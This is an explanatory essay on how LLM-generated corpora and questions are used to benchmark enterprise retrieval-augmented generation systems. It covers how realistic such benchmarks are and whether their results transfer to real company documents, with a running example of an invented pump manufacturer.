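# LLM-generated corpora as evaluation benchmarks: realism and the transfer of results to real company documents

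## What an LLM-generated benchmark consists of and why companies use one

An LLM-generated benchmark is a test of search and question-answering systems for which a large language model (LLM) wrote some or all of the material: the questions, the reference answers and, in some cases, the documents to be searched. Companies and researchers mostly use such benchmarks to compare systems meant for internal documents, such as emails, chat threads, support tickets and meeting notes, because companies can almost never publish the real ones. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), for example, contains about 500,000 generated documents from an invented technology company and 500 questions about them.

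### The system under test

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first finds documents relevant to a question and a language model then writes an answer from them. Retrieval is needed because a language model on its own has no access to a company's files. It can use only what it learned in training and the text supplied with the question.

Harrow Pumps is an invented manufacturer with eighty employees. In March its P4 pump starts leaking at customer sites. A service technician opens a ticket and traces the leaks to a shaft seal from a supplier, Orrin. Engineers argue about replacements in a chat channel. In April the company decides at a meeting to switch to another supplier, Velda, and someone records the decision in the minutes. Nobody updates the purchasing guide, which still lists Orrin. In September a newly hired buyer asks the company's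 search assistant, "Who supplies the shaft seal for the P4, and why did we change?"

The part of the system that selects documents is the retriever. It comes in roughly three designs:

- Keyword matching, usually with a formula called BM25, which gives a document a higher score the more of the question's words it contains, with extra weight for rare words. "P4" is a rare word, so this works well here.
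- Vector similarity. An embedding model turns each passage and the question into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the retriever returns the nearest passages. This can find a message about "the gasket problem" that never mentions a seal.
- An agent, meaning a language model with file-search tools that opens folders, reads, and searches again until it has enough or runs out of time.

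The answering model then receives the question and the selected documents and writes a reply. The retriever and the answering model can fail independently. The retriever may miss the minutes. It may also find both the minutes and the outdated guide, and the answering model may then base its reply on the guide.

### The parts of a benchmark and the usual scores

A benchmark for such a system needs a collection of documents (a corpus), a set of questions, and a way of grading. Each question also needs the documents and the answer that count as right, called the gold documents and the gold answer. For the buyer's question, the gold documents are the ticket and the April minutes, and the gold answer is that Velda supplies the seal, because Orrin's seals leaked. The purchasing guide is a distractor, a document that looks relevant but doesn't answer the question.

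Recall at k (Recall@k) scores the retriever by the share of a question's gold documents that appear among its first k results. If the retriever returns the purchasing guide, the minutes, a sales brochure for the P4, the ticket and the chat thread, in that order, Recall@1 is 0, Recall@3 is 1/2 and Recall@5 is 1. The benchmark's figure is the average over all questions. Recall never falls as k grows, so a recall figure means little without its k. Recall@5 also doesn't penalize the retriever for ranking the guide first, even though the guide is not a gold document.

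Answer correctness evaluates the whole system by checking whether its answer agrees with the gold answer. A second language model, the judge model, usually does the grading, because a letter-by-letter comparison would fail good answers. For example, "Velda" and "we've bought from Velda since April" are both right. Sun and colleagues' judge model gives a yes or no. It accepts differences of style and extra detail, but fails an answer that conflicts with the gold answer on a fact or a quantity. They measure completeness separately by splitting the gold answer into single facts and calculating the share that the system's answer supports. The answer "Velda" alone might be graded correct but score only 1/2 on completeness, because it doesn't mention the leaks.

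Correctness and recall often diverge. A system that found only the chat thread could still give the right answer if the engineers discussed the decision there. A system can also give the right answer without having found anything, which is more troublesome and happens often on public benchmarks.

### Why the documents are rarely real

The obvious way to test a search system for companies is on a company's files, with questions from its employees, but the first obstacle is confidentiality. *WinSyn* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project that generates company emails, describes real corpora as private, proprietary and sensitive for compliance reasons. Even the small Harrow case involves a customer's name, a supplier's failings and probably an engineer's rude remarks about a colleague.

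The sale of Spirit Airlines' internal records in 2026 gives some idea of what it takes to transfer such data. The airline shut down in May, and in August *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reported that Google had won the records in the bankruptcy auction and planned to use them to improve its AI models. The flight attendants' union sued, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal. A judge approved it in November, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026), but only after Google had agreed to leave out medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records, remove identifying details, and let an independent assessor review the result. The data include an estimated 100 million emails, but they go to one buyer for training, so they don't help researchers who need a corpus that anyone can download and use.

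The other obstacle is labelling. Somebody has to write the questions, answer them and find the documents that support each answer, and at Harrow only a person who knows the P4 story could say that the guide is out of date. Such people are expensive and have other work. Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *EnronQA* that older public question sets took either a massive human effort or access to a service where people ask questions anyway, such as Google or Bing. Checking each of 500,000 documents against each of 500 questions would take 250 million judgements, and Sun and colleagues call exhaustive annotation at that scale infeasible. When the documents are generated, the benchmark's builders know where they put many of the facts, though this doesn't remove the labelling problem entirely.

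### The Enron exception

One large archive of real company email has been public since 2003, when the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released the emails of the energy company Enron during its investigation of western energy markets. The original release held more than 600,000 messages from 158 inboxes. A cleaned version from 2015, which leaves out emails that former participants asked to have removed, holds 517,401 messages from 150 inboxes.

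Ryan and colleagues turned this version into a benchmark by having a language model write questions about the emails. They removed 289,303 near-duplicates, more than half of the archive, which shows how repetitive real company mail can be. These included daily automated reports, subscriptions and forwarded threads. Further filters for length, language and offensive content left 103,638 emails, and the benchmark has 528,304 question-answer pairs. Its documents are therefore real, but much tidier than those a search system would have to handle on a live mail server.

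Researchers still use the Enron archive because they have few alternatives. In *OrgForge*, a framework for simulating companies, Flynt (2026) calls it the canonical corporate email dataset but criticises it for being two decades old and coming from a single, pathological organisation. Enron and Avocado, a more recent corporate archive, are also both limited to email. An email archive from Harrow would lack both gold documents, the ticket and the minutes.

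### Why Wikipedia is a poor substitute

Public text has none of these legal problems, and most well-known question-answering benchmarks use Wikipedia or ordinary web pages. But language models have trained on the same text. If the answering model learned the answer in training, a correct reply doesn't show that the retriever found anything.

Ryan and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, questions paired with either the right document or a random one. They varied the share of right documents to simulate retrievers with a Recall@1 from 0 to 1, then compared the scores with the model's scores without documents. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the simulated retriever improved the score only when its Recall@1 was above about 0.85. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, the threshold was about 0.5. On the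 Enron questions, the score always rose with Recall@1, and the model scored below 5% without documents.

That last figure makes the Enron benchmark look somewhat better than it should. Ryan and colleagues built the benchmark by discarding or rewriting every question that either of two models could answer without the email. One of those models was Llama 3.1 70B itself, so it was almost certain to score low. The filter is still sensible, and the results for TriviaQA and Natural Questions don't depend on it.

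Newer models show the same problem. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from three public benchmarks without giving them any documents. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the models got 50%, 46% and 31% right. Across all three benchmarks, scores ranged from 31% to 82%. Liu and colleagues call this problem knowledge leakage. They expect it to grow as each public benchmark appears in more training data, a process they call benchmark aging.

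Invented material can make it harder for models to answer from memory, but the invention has to be thorough. *Construction of a Japanese RAG Benchmark Using Synthetic Documents* (Li, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) uses text that a language model wrote about things that do not exist, on the argument that no model could have met them in training. But when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for new questions and passages, and told it to use different entities and make the passage necessary, the tested models still answered between 18% and 53% of the questions without the passage. In one of the nine pairings of model and benchmark, the model answered more of the new questions this way than of the old ones. Liu and colleagues got much better results when they replaced every name in an existing question and its documents with an unfamiliar one, and rejected any result that a model could still answer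 unaided in three tries. The range then fell to between 1% and 17%. A synthetic benchmark therefore needs its own run without documents before anyone relies on it, and another for each new generation of models, since these may have been trained on the published benchmark.

Public text also differs in form from company documents. An encyclopaedia article covers one subject, explains its terms and makes sense by itself. Sutradhar and colleagues describe how a company decision may first appear in an email, change in a later discussion, be justified in a planning document and end up in a ticket, with nothing linking the four. A reply of "sounds good" may be the only record of an approval. Searches often depend on project codenames and in-house abbreviations that mean nothing to outsiders.

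Some public company text comes closer than Wikipedia does. *ENTLORE* (2026), another benchmark for company question answering, lists TechQA, which is built on real technical-support questions; WixQA, which pairs real user queries with expert answers drawn from help articles; and EKRAG, which covers corporate releases, blogs and reports. These are useful, but companies wrote most of the documents for outsiders. Harrow's equivalent would be the P4 brochure and the repair manual, neither of which contains the answer to the buyer's question.

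### Generated questions, or generated documents as well

The term "synthetic benchmark" is used for two quite different things, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about what such tests can show.

In a synthetic question set, such as the Enron benchmark, the documents are real and only the questions and gold answers come from a language model (the authoring model). *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents DataMorgana, a tool for generating such sets. The user specifies the kinds of question to expect and their proportions, and the tool writes matching questions about the user's documents. Filice and colleagues tried it on public collections and on two private ones from government services. Harrow could do the same with its own files, but it couldn't show the result to anyone else.

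In a synthetic corpus, a language model or a simulation generates the documents as well, usually with matching questions. Examples are EnterpriseRAG-Bench, *WinSyn*, *OrgForge* and the Japanese benchmark. Anyone can publish such a corpus, and a vendor with no access to customers' files can still test on it. More can go wrong, though, because the corpus contains duplicates, jargon and outdated guides only if someone put them there. Real documents already contain the ones the retriever will encounter in use, so when only the questions are generated, the only doubt is whether employees would ask them.

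In either case, the question is how well results on the synthetic benchmark transfer to real documents and real questions. Most experiments on transfer have kept real documents and replaced only the questions with generated ones, with varying agreement between the two sets of results. These experiments provide little evidence about fully generated corpora.

### Comparing two rankings

A company choosing between products usually cares more about their order than their scores, so experiments on transfer often report how well two rankings agree. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which is based on whether both benchmarks rank the same system higher in each possible pair. With no ties, tau is the number of pairs on which the benchmarks agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to -1 for reversed orders, and is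 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

Suppose a synthetic benchmark ranks four systems A, B, C, D, and a test on real documents ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six pairs of systems, five are in the same order in both rankings and one, B–C, is reversed, so tau = (5 - 1) / 6 = 0.67.

With so few systems, tau is a coarse measure, since a single swap of neighbours lowers it by a third of a point. It also ignores how far apart the scores are and where in the ranking the swap happens. If the real test had instead ranked the systems B, A, C, D, tau would still be 0.67, but Harrow would have bought the second-best system if it had chosen the synthetic benchmark's winner.

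## Deciding which claim the benchmark has to support

Suppose Harrow has about 40,000 documents and three candidates for its search assistant: keyword search, vector search, and an agent that explores the company's folders. It has no labelled questions, so someone suggests picking the one that scores highest on a synthetic corpus. Whether that's sensible depends on what Harrow wants to conclude from the scores.

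Psychologists and educational testers study this problem as validity, roughly the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score for a particular use. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) applies the idea to AI. It treats validity as a property of the claim drawn from a score, so one dataset can support some claims and not others. It quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Not every theorist agrees, but several professional organisations for testing endorse this view.

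The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that solves Mathematical Olympiad problems. It can probably solve textbook linear algebra too, but whether it reasons like a human expert is much less clear. Harrow's question is closer to the textbook case, because anyone can check whether a buyer got the right supplier. For such claims, Salaudeen and colleagues put most weight on criterion validity, meaning evidence that the thing measured predicts the thing claimed. Here that would be evidence that scores on generated documents predict scores on real ones. Agreement with an established benchmark is a weak substitute, because that benchmark may itself be invalid. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), researchers have tested few if any benchmarks for construct validity, or whether they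 measure the ability they are supposed to.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, suggests finding the gaps by writing down the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period, once for the test and once for the intended use. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, compared Harrow's three designs on the EnterpriseRAG-Bench corpus. The object they tested was a retriever attached to one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, while Harrow would probably buy a product with a different model. The cases were questions about an invented AI company, not pumps. The outcome was agreement with a gold answer, while Harrow needs to know whether somebody orders the right seal. How much these differences matter depends on the claim the benchmark has to support.

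### Five claims in rising order

Harrow might want any of the following conclusions, and each assumes more about the data than the one before it:

1. The agent has a specific defect: it sometimes invents an answer when the files contain none.
2. Changing one condition changes performance: the agent gets worse as the archive grows.
3. Keyword search beats the agent.
4. Keyword search will answer 60% of employees' questions correctly.
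5. Keyword search is ready for employees to use.

A claim that a system has a defect requires little of the benchmark. To show that a system gives unsupported answers, for example, the benchmark only needs questions that an employee could ask, even if rarely, and whose answers are really absent from the corpus. EnterpriseRAG-Bench has 20 such questions. Wang and colleagues report that set-ups that search once decline to answer when they find no support, whereas an agent that keeps exploring can settle on an unsupported answer. To refute the claim, someone has to read the failing cases, because if the answer turns up in a stray chat message, the agent was right and the gold answer was wrong. Estimating how often the defect occurs is harder, because the frequency depends on the mix of questions.

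To support a claim about one condition, a benchmark has to change only that condition, and the change has to resemble the one that happens in a company. Wang and colleagues started with 1,144 documents, including all the gold documents and a set of distractors, and added background documents in 27 steps up to 511,959. They used the same 500 questions and answering model throughout. The scores below are the average share of gold facts per answer, with zero for any answer the judge model marked wrong.

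| Documents | Keyword search | Vector search | File agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

The limit on model calls does not fully explain the agent's decline. Wang and colleagues allowed it 80 calls per question, and in the full corpus it ran out on 31% of questions, but its scores also fell on the questions it finished in time. When they replaced its folder tools with ranked keyword search and kept the same model and call limit, its score on a sample of 150 questions in the full corpus rose from 36.9 to 69.4. This is good evidence that the agent's problem was finding the documents.

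The result might still not hold for other agents. With the same model and the smallest corpus, three agent programs scored 86.3, 82.3 and 43.9. It also might not hold at Harrow if the archive grows mainly through automated reports in a folder that no agent would open.

When the claim is that one system beats another, errors that affect both equally cancel out, so the corpus can be too easy or too hard as long as it doesn't favour one design. *SynAE* (2026), a paper on synthetic tests for tool-using agents, lists matching difficulty and preserved rankings as separate ways to judge a synthetic benchmark. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* that bias may distort absolute scores more than comparisons between systems.

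Wang and colleagues point out that their data favours keyword search, because the questions contain exact names and terms and the distractors resemble the gold documents in meaning but get the facts wrong. When they reworded about 150 questions, keyword search still beat vector search in the smallest corpus, by 63.9 to 51.8. The agent beat keyword search by 9.4 points on the reworded questions, compared with 5.7 in a separate run with the original wording. They ran this check only on corpora of 1,144 and 2,254 documents, where the agent was ahead anyway. It remains open whether keyword search would keep its lead in large corpora if employees phrased their questions loosely.

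The mix of questions can also reverse the order. At 42,587 documents, close to Harrow's size, keyword search leads the agent by only 2.3 points. On questions that require every relevant document, such as "Which customers have reported P4 leaks?", the agent leads by 56 to 27. These make up 20 of the 500 questions, or 4%. From the overall averages, the scores on the other 480 work out at about 62.6 for keyword search and 59.0 for the agent. If a share p of Harrow's questions were of this exhaustive type, the expected scores would be:

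- keyword search: 62.6 − 35.6p
- agent: 59.0 − 3.0p

The agent does better once p exceeds about 11%. This threshold is rough because it is based on only 20 questions, but Harrow could learn a lot by counting such requests in a month of help-desk messages. Harrow should also consider cost, since the agent used 60 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per question as keyword search at about half Harrow's size.

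A claim that the system will answer 60% of questions correctly can't rely on errors cancelling out. The questions, the documents and the strictness of the grading all have to match Harrow's. Suppose keyword search answers 90% of simple lookups and 30% of exhaustive questions correctly. It would score 78% on a benchmark with 80% lookups and 20% exhaustive questions, but 60% for a workforce that asks the two types equally often, even if the data contained no mistakes. A clearly different score on a sample of real questions would refute the claim.

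Simulating survey respondents with language models raises a similar problem. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports that a synthetic sample can agree well with real data in one respect and less well in another, so no single measure of agreement is enough.

Readiness for use depends on the whole system, including the people who act on the answers. Reynolds shows why good results from separate tests don't establish it. Suppose the assistant answers 20% of questions wrongly, and another study finds that buyers who check the cited source catch 90% of wrong answers. Multiplying the 20% error rate by the 10% of errors that buyers miss suggests that only 2% of questions end in an undetected error. But if most of Harrow's errors come from outdated guides, the cited sources will agree with the wrong answers, and buyers will catch few of them.

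In a similar case, Magesh and colleagues, whose evaluation Reynolds cites, found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for two legal-research tools. Vendors had advertised these tools as free of hallucinations because they retrieved from trusted databases.

No property of a synthetic corpus could by itself establish readiness. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend fixing the acceptable risk before looking at the evidence, and demanding more evidence where errors do more harm. Ruling out a wrong seal in a pump that carries solvent should take more evidence than ruling out a wrong meeting date. Reynolds notes that a company can also skip the benchmark and measure errors in its own finished work. For Harrow this would mean a supervised trial, in which one serious undetected error could refute a claim of readiness, however good the benchmark score.

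### What generated data measures better than real data

Generated data can be better than real documents for the less ambitious claims. The clearest example is RIKER, from Roig's (2025) *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. A program fills a database with invented tenants, rents and employees, then uses templates to write leases, field reports and staff reviews from it. The database is therefore an exact answer key, even for questions like the total monthly rent across one landlord's leases. To get that figure from real leases, somebody would have to read them all.

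It is even harder to establish that an answer is absent from a real archive, because someone would have to rule out every document. Roig asks about names that the program could have used but didn't, so any specific answer must be invented. In a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 95.1% of the answerable ones right but invented answers to 17.3% of the others. GLM-4.5 got 96.7% of the answerable ones right and invented answers to only 2.1% of the others. A benchmark with only answerable questions would have made the two models look nearly the same.

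Generation also lets a builder vary one condition at a time. Harrow can't make its archive 450 times larger to test the effect of size, or produce a copy without any outdated guides. And if a benchmark leaks into training data, the builder can generate another with facts that no model has been trained on.

Roig did this with RIKER, making four corpora with the same settings but different names, dates and questions. The two best of four models each averaged 83.8% and varied by only 1.5 percentage points between corpora. They swapped places from one corpus to the next, while the other two stayed third and fourth. The result is therefore repeatable, but it may not hold on real leases, because all four corpora come from the same templates and would share any flaw in them.

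### Is success on synthetic documents at least necessary?

Roig argues that success on RIKER is necessary for success on real documents but doesn't guarantee it. In Roig's view, a system that can't extract known facts from synthetic documents will fail on real ones. If this is right, Harrow can use a synthetic benchmark to eliminate candidates, even if it can't use one to choose the winner.

The concession that success isn't sufficient answers an objection known as the reality gap. Roig takes it from Steinhoff and Hind, who argue that simulating a domain requires real data about that domain, which is the data the simulation was supposed to replace. To generate a realistic Harrow archive, someone would need to know how many of its guides are out of date and how often its engineers write "gasket" when they mean a seal, and they could learn this only from the archive itself. The objection is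 serious for a claim about the share of correct answers, which depends on such proportions, but it matters little for a claim about a defect, because a possible case is enough to show one.

The "necessary" half also assumes that synthetic documents are never harder than real ones in any way that matters. Roig's list of limitations gives this some support. RIKER's documents contain no scanning errors, contradictions or specialist jargon, and a model that can't find the rent in a clean lease is unlikely to find it in a smudged one. But synthetic documents can still be harder in other respects.

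The premise can fail when the way a test is built causes the error. In Wang and colleagues' smallest corpus, more than a third of the 1,144 documents were included because they look relevant to some question but don't answer it correctly. No real archive of that size would have so many near misses. Vector search's score of 58.1 on that corpus is therefore weak evidence that it would do badly on a small company's files.

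The test can also impose a condition that never arises in use. Roig put the entire corpus into the model's prompt instead of retrieving from it. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM-4.6 came second of 33 models, with 90.5% correct. With about 200,000, it came last of 11, with 34.3%. The keyword set-up in Wang and colleagues' study used about 5,800 tokens per question. A company with a similar set-up would never encounter the failure at 200,000 tokens, so if it rejected GLM-4.6 for that result, it would lose a strong candidate.

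Real documents may also carry helpful cues that synthetic ones lack. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two versions of the same documents, one with real names and one with invented names, so that "Geoffrey Hinton" became "Caleb Ardent". Without the documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions with real names and almost zero on those with invented names. A single round of retrieval widened this gap by 4 points for GPT-5-mini, even though both versions contain the same facts. Several rounds of searching and reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't remove it.

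Much of the problem was in retrieval, which found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented. When the models received all the gold documents along with some distractors, they did at least as well with invented names as with real ones, perhaps because what they had memorized no longer interfered. Gu and colleagues therefore call failure on purely synthetic tasks ambiguous, because the reasoning may be too hard or the model may lack background knowledge that it normally uses.

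This is a counterexample to the "necessary" claim, but it applies to Harrow only to a limited extent. Gu and colleagues used a retriever that relies on a language model to index the documents, and keyword search should depend much less on whether a name is famous. No model will have learned about the P4 in training anyway. Models may well have learned about Harrow's larger customers, the chemicals they pump and the industry standards for seals, and an invented corpus that renames all of these would remove that advantage. Real archives also repeat facts. If a dozen emails mention the switch to Velda, a retriever has a dozen chances to find it, whereas a generated corpus may state each fact only once.

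Failure on a synthetic benchmark is a good reason to investigate a system, and a good reason to reject it once someone has read the failing cases and ruled out these explanations. Harrow's test case is vector search, which trails keyword search by 20 points at 42,587 documents. Wang and colleagues' rewording check makes it less likely that exact wording explains the whole gap, though they ran it only on small corpora. They also used only one embedding model, a small one with 0.6 billion parameters. Harrow could reasonably drop a product built on that model, but should run the benchmark separately on a product with a stronger one.

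## Generating the documents

The simplest way to build a synthetic corpus is to describe a company to a language model and repeatedly ask it for a document. Harrow could generate thousands of plausible emails this way in an afternoon, but they would make a poor archive.

Documents that a model writes with little guidance tend to repeat each other. Sun and colleagues tested this while building EnterpriseRAG-Bench. They had a model write 100 documents from only an overview of the invented company, and a judge model found that over 40% were very similar to another document in the set. The share varied with the model and its randomness setting, but the problem always occurred. Without more specific guidance, the model kept writing about the same few themes.

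Real company mail is repetitive too, as the Enron archive showed, but the repeated details in forwarded threads and automated reports mostly agree. If a model invents a late P4 shipment in two separate emails, it may give different customers and dates, and a question about the delay then has two answers.

The emails would also contradict each other in larger ways. In Roig's example, a program fills in 100 staff evaluations independently of one another. One department ends up with several managers, and a manager in one evaluation turns up in another department in the next. The question of which manager wrote the most evaluations then has no stable answer.

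For each of ten invented incidents, Flynt had a model write five documents from the same brief, either separately or with all the earlier documents in the prompt. Including the earlier documents raised agreement on names and ticket numbers from 0.65 to 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, but hardly changed fidelity to the brief (0.53 and 0.54). If the model invents a cause for the failure in an early document, it repeats that cause in the later ones, which Flynt calls consistent hallucination.

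Builders therefore start with a scaffold, a structured plan from which they generate the documents. Their methods differ mainly in how much the scaffold fixes in advance. Fixing every fact makes the answers reliable, but the documents tend to be stiff. If the scaffold fixes only the topics, a large corpus costs little to generate, but facts can contradict each other without anyone noticing.

### Templates filled from a database

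RIKER builds its documents from a database that fixes every fact in advance. Roig's program fills the database from pools of names that all three document types share, so the sales agent who closes a lease also files the field report about it and appears in a staff evaluation. The templates vary the tone from formal to casual, reorder sections, include or omit optional clauses, and swap standard phrases.

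No language model writes any of the text, so an extra document costs almost nothing and can't contain an invented fact. The method could produce far more documents, but Roig wanted each corpus to fit into a model's prompt, so the largest has only 637 (60 leases, 381 field reports and 196 evaluations).

Text generated from templates is less varied. Templates would suit Harrow's purchase orders and inspection reports, which real companies also produce from forms. They wouldn't suit the chat thread in which engineers argue about seals, because nobody can write templates for all the ways people interrupt, joke and change their minds. A retriever may also find a fact more easily than it would in real text if the fact appears in only a few standard phrasings.

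### Writing out a simulated world

Another approach is to work out what happened in the company first and then generate text about it.

In *CorporateBench*, Hamilton, Sun and colleagues (2026) began with an ontology, a formal list of the things that can exist in a company and how they may be related. It includes departments, employees, projects, tasks and meetings. They generated a valid hierarchy for each of four invented firms and simulated 90 days of tasks, meetings and reorganisations. The result is a graph that records how relationships change, so an employee can have one manager in week two and another in week nine. They then generated emails, agendas, minutes and calendar entries around pieces of text derived from the graph. They modelled the structure of the emails on the Enron archive and varied topics, personalities and formality.

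The smallest firm has 12 employees and 353 documents, and the largest has 10,210 employees and 232,692 documents. The method clearly scales, but even the largest corpus has far fewer documents per employee than most office workers receive in a quarter. The four firms have between 23 and 32 documents per employee for the quarter, or about one every three or four days.

*OrgForge* divides the work more strictly between language models and a conventional program. On each simulated day, language models propose activities for their departments in a structured format, and the program accepts or rejects them. For example, it rejects a proposal that involves a nonexistent person, or a celebration while the company's computer systems are failing. The program logs each event and gives the relevant facts to a language model, which writes the document. In Flynt's 60-day reference run, 41 simulated employees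 produced 4,788 items, including 3,158 chat threads and 552 emails.

The log also lets a builder ask which affected customers never complained, and know the answer. This is possible because the program triggers a customer's email only under set conditions, such as a failure in a component the customer uses.

On the same ten incidents, *OrgForge* scored 0.996 for fidelity, against about 0.54 for the two methods without a log. The comparison is rough because Flynt scored about 20 documents per incident for *OrgForge* and five for the others, and checked the *OrgForge* documents against the log and the others against the brief. The gap is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

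Having a program keep the log while a model writes the documents prevents errors in the log better than in the documents. For example, a model might write a friendly code review but enter "changes requested" in the accompanying form. The program follows the form, so the log is correct, but the corpus contains a review that reads like an approval.

A near-perfect fidelity score also has a drawback, because it means the documents nearly always include the names, numbers and causes in the log, whereas an engineer at Harrow might just write "that seal thing again". This explicitness probably makes retrieval easier, especially by keyword. Flynt varies the writing by giving the model notes on each employee's mood and habits, so that a stressed engineer writes tersely, but this affects the tone of the documents more than how they name things.

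*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a Google project for testing agents that analyse company data, gives the user more control over what happens. The user describes a business and the complications it should have. A language model proposes types of event, some routine and some disruptive, which the user can edit before approving. The system then turns each type into a short program made of twelve basic operations, such as creating a table or writing a document, and runs the events on a virtual calendar.

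For example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' choice of milk on day 3. This event produces a frozen copy of the old sales table, a new column that is empty for earlier sales, and a memo about the change. The three agree because they come from the same event. Harrow's switch to Velda could similarly produce a new supplier record and the April minutes, while the purchasing guide stays wrong because no event updates it.

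In *SynthCorp*, generating the data for a small coffee business with 11 documents and 33 tables took 27 minutes and 96 calls to a language model. A 20-store chain with about 1,400 documents and 1.5 million table rows took roughly eleven and a half hours and 2,900 calls. The system saves calls by compiling each type of event only once (90 types were enough for 834 scheduled events) and by using programs to fill in most of the table rows. Each document still needs a language model, so these methods would save much less on an archive made up mostly of emails and chat.

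Sutradhar and colleagues considered letting simulated employees interact freely for *WinSyn*, but rejected the idea because the employees might wander off on tangents and nobody would know the right answers. Instead, they expand a short story in stages:

1. A model reads the story and invents a company with 20 to 25 employees and their reporting lines.
2. It plans 5 to 10 projects with dates and dependencies.
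3. It divides each project into 5 to 10 tasks.
4. It writes a daily diary for each task, with who did what, what blocked the work and who fixed it.
5. It writes questions and answers from the diaries.
6. It writes the emails, one thread per task, which may add details but must not change the answers.

Generated documents can be based on real material. Two of the four *WinSyn* datasets are based on an engineering blog post by the payments company Stripe and the release notes for VS Code, a code editor. *EmailBench* (2026), a small test for email agents, has 65 new messages on themes from the Enron archive, with a matching invented calendar, contacts and tasks. Real starting material makes the subject matter more believable, but the emails are still synthetic.

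Staged expansion needs little human work, but it requires rounds of criticism and revision at each stage. The resulting datasets are also small. Each *WinSyn* dataset has 127 to 181 emails, or about six or seven per employee over more than three months. The projects are unusually tidy because each must open with a kickoff and end with a formal closure. Sutradhar and colleagues themselves point out that abandoned threads and unanswered emails carry meaning in real companies. Harrow has surely had projects that nobody closed, and this scheme has no obvious way to include them.

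### Starting from the questions

A simulated history doesn't necessarily contain the evidence for a good, hard question. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, HERB, that avoids this problem because the questions were written first. Experts at Salesforce wrote 41 question templates and the steps needed to answer them. One template is about which features of a product people discussed but never built. The experts then designed nine workflows that would produce the evidence needed, three each for planning, developing and supporting a product.

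In one workflow, an employee drafts a requirements document and shares it in a chat channel. A colleague comments there, and two others suggest changes in a meeting. To answer the question, the system must give the employee IDs of the author and all the reviewers. The meeting transcript contains only names, and two employees may have the same name, so the system also has to check the staff records. As a distraction, another employee asks for feedback on an unrelated design document during the same period, and several teams may appear to be working on the same product at the planning stage, although only one continues.

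The pipeline links documents to questions as it creates them, so builders don't have to search for evidence afterwards. The main drawback is the expert time it takes. Sutradhar and colleagues note that HERB's templates and workflows are specific to software, and experts would have to redesign much of them for another field. Harrow would need workflows for field repairs and changes of supplier.

*ENTLORE* raises the more basic objection that when builders arrange documents along a planned path to the answer, each step is stated explicitly somewhere. But routine records leave many connections out. An engineer at Harrow may write "north rig" in a report without explaining that it is the P4 test bench, because every reader already knows. A system that is good at collecting stated facts could do well on HERB and still fail to connect that report to the P4.

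*ENTLORE* avoids this because each of its 2,341 documents is an anonymised transcription of one real company document, with names replaced consistently and dates shifted but kept in order. Abbreviations and omissions survive because they come from the original documents rather than from a model. This is the most convincing way to get realistic documents, but it needs a company that will allow publication.

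### Half a million documents from a plan

Sun and colleagues produced 511,962 documents, more than twice as many as the largest *CorporateBench* firm has, by fixing less in advance. People worked with a language model on a scaffold of five parts:

- an overview of the company, with its products, business model, competitors, size and funding
- a list of its major initiatives
- a directory of employees with their roles and managers
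- a folder structure for each of the nine source types, which include chat, email, tickets and meeting transcripts
- instruction files throughout the folders that describe in plain language what belongs there, for example that the GitHub folders hold proposed code changes and not bug reports

The scaffold specifies what the company does and who works there. Most individual facts, such as which customer complained on a given day, first appear when the model writes a document. No separate database or event log records them, so the generated text is the source of truth for most questions.

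Cost explains this looser control. Using Sun and colleagues' figures for average length, the corpus comes to about 2.5 billion characters, or roughly 600 million output tokens at four characters per token. Every thousand tokens of background added to each prompt would add 512 million input tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore generated a core of closely connected documents at high cost and the bulk of the corpus cheaply.

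For the core, they split the initiatives into projects of about 100 documents each. The model first writes a detailed project description and a list of the planned documents, then assigns employees to the project. When it writes a document, its prompt includes that description and list, the company overview and the folder instructions. It can also open existing sibling documents, so meeting minutes can refer to a ticket in the corpus. For questions that require every relevant document, the pipeline makes groups of 4 to 10 documents with the whole group in the prompt, and spreads the facts so that no single document contains the full answer.

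The prompt for the bulk documents contains only the overview, the initiatives, the folder instructions and the file paths of other documents on the same topic. It leaves out the employee directory, so many of these documents mention employees who don't exist in the company. Sun and colleagues consider this harmless for their questions, because those that involve people or several documents use only the core documents. But it may give systems an unintended clue, since a retriever would do better on those questions if it favoured documents with known employees and many cross-references.

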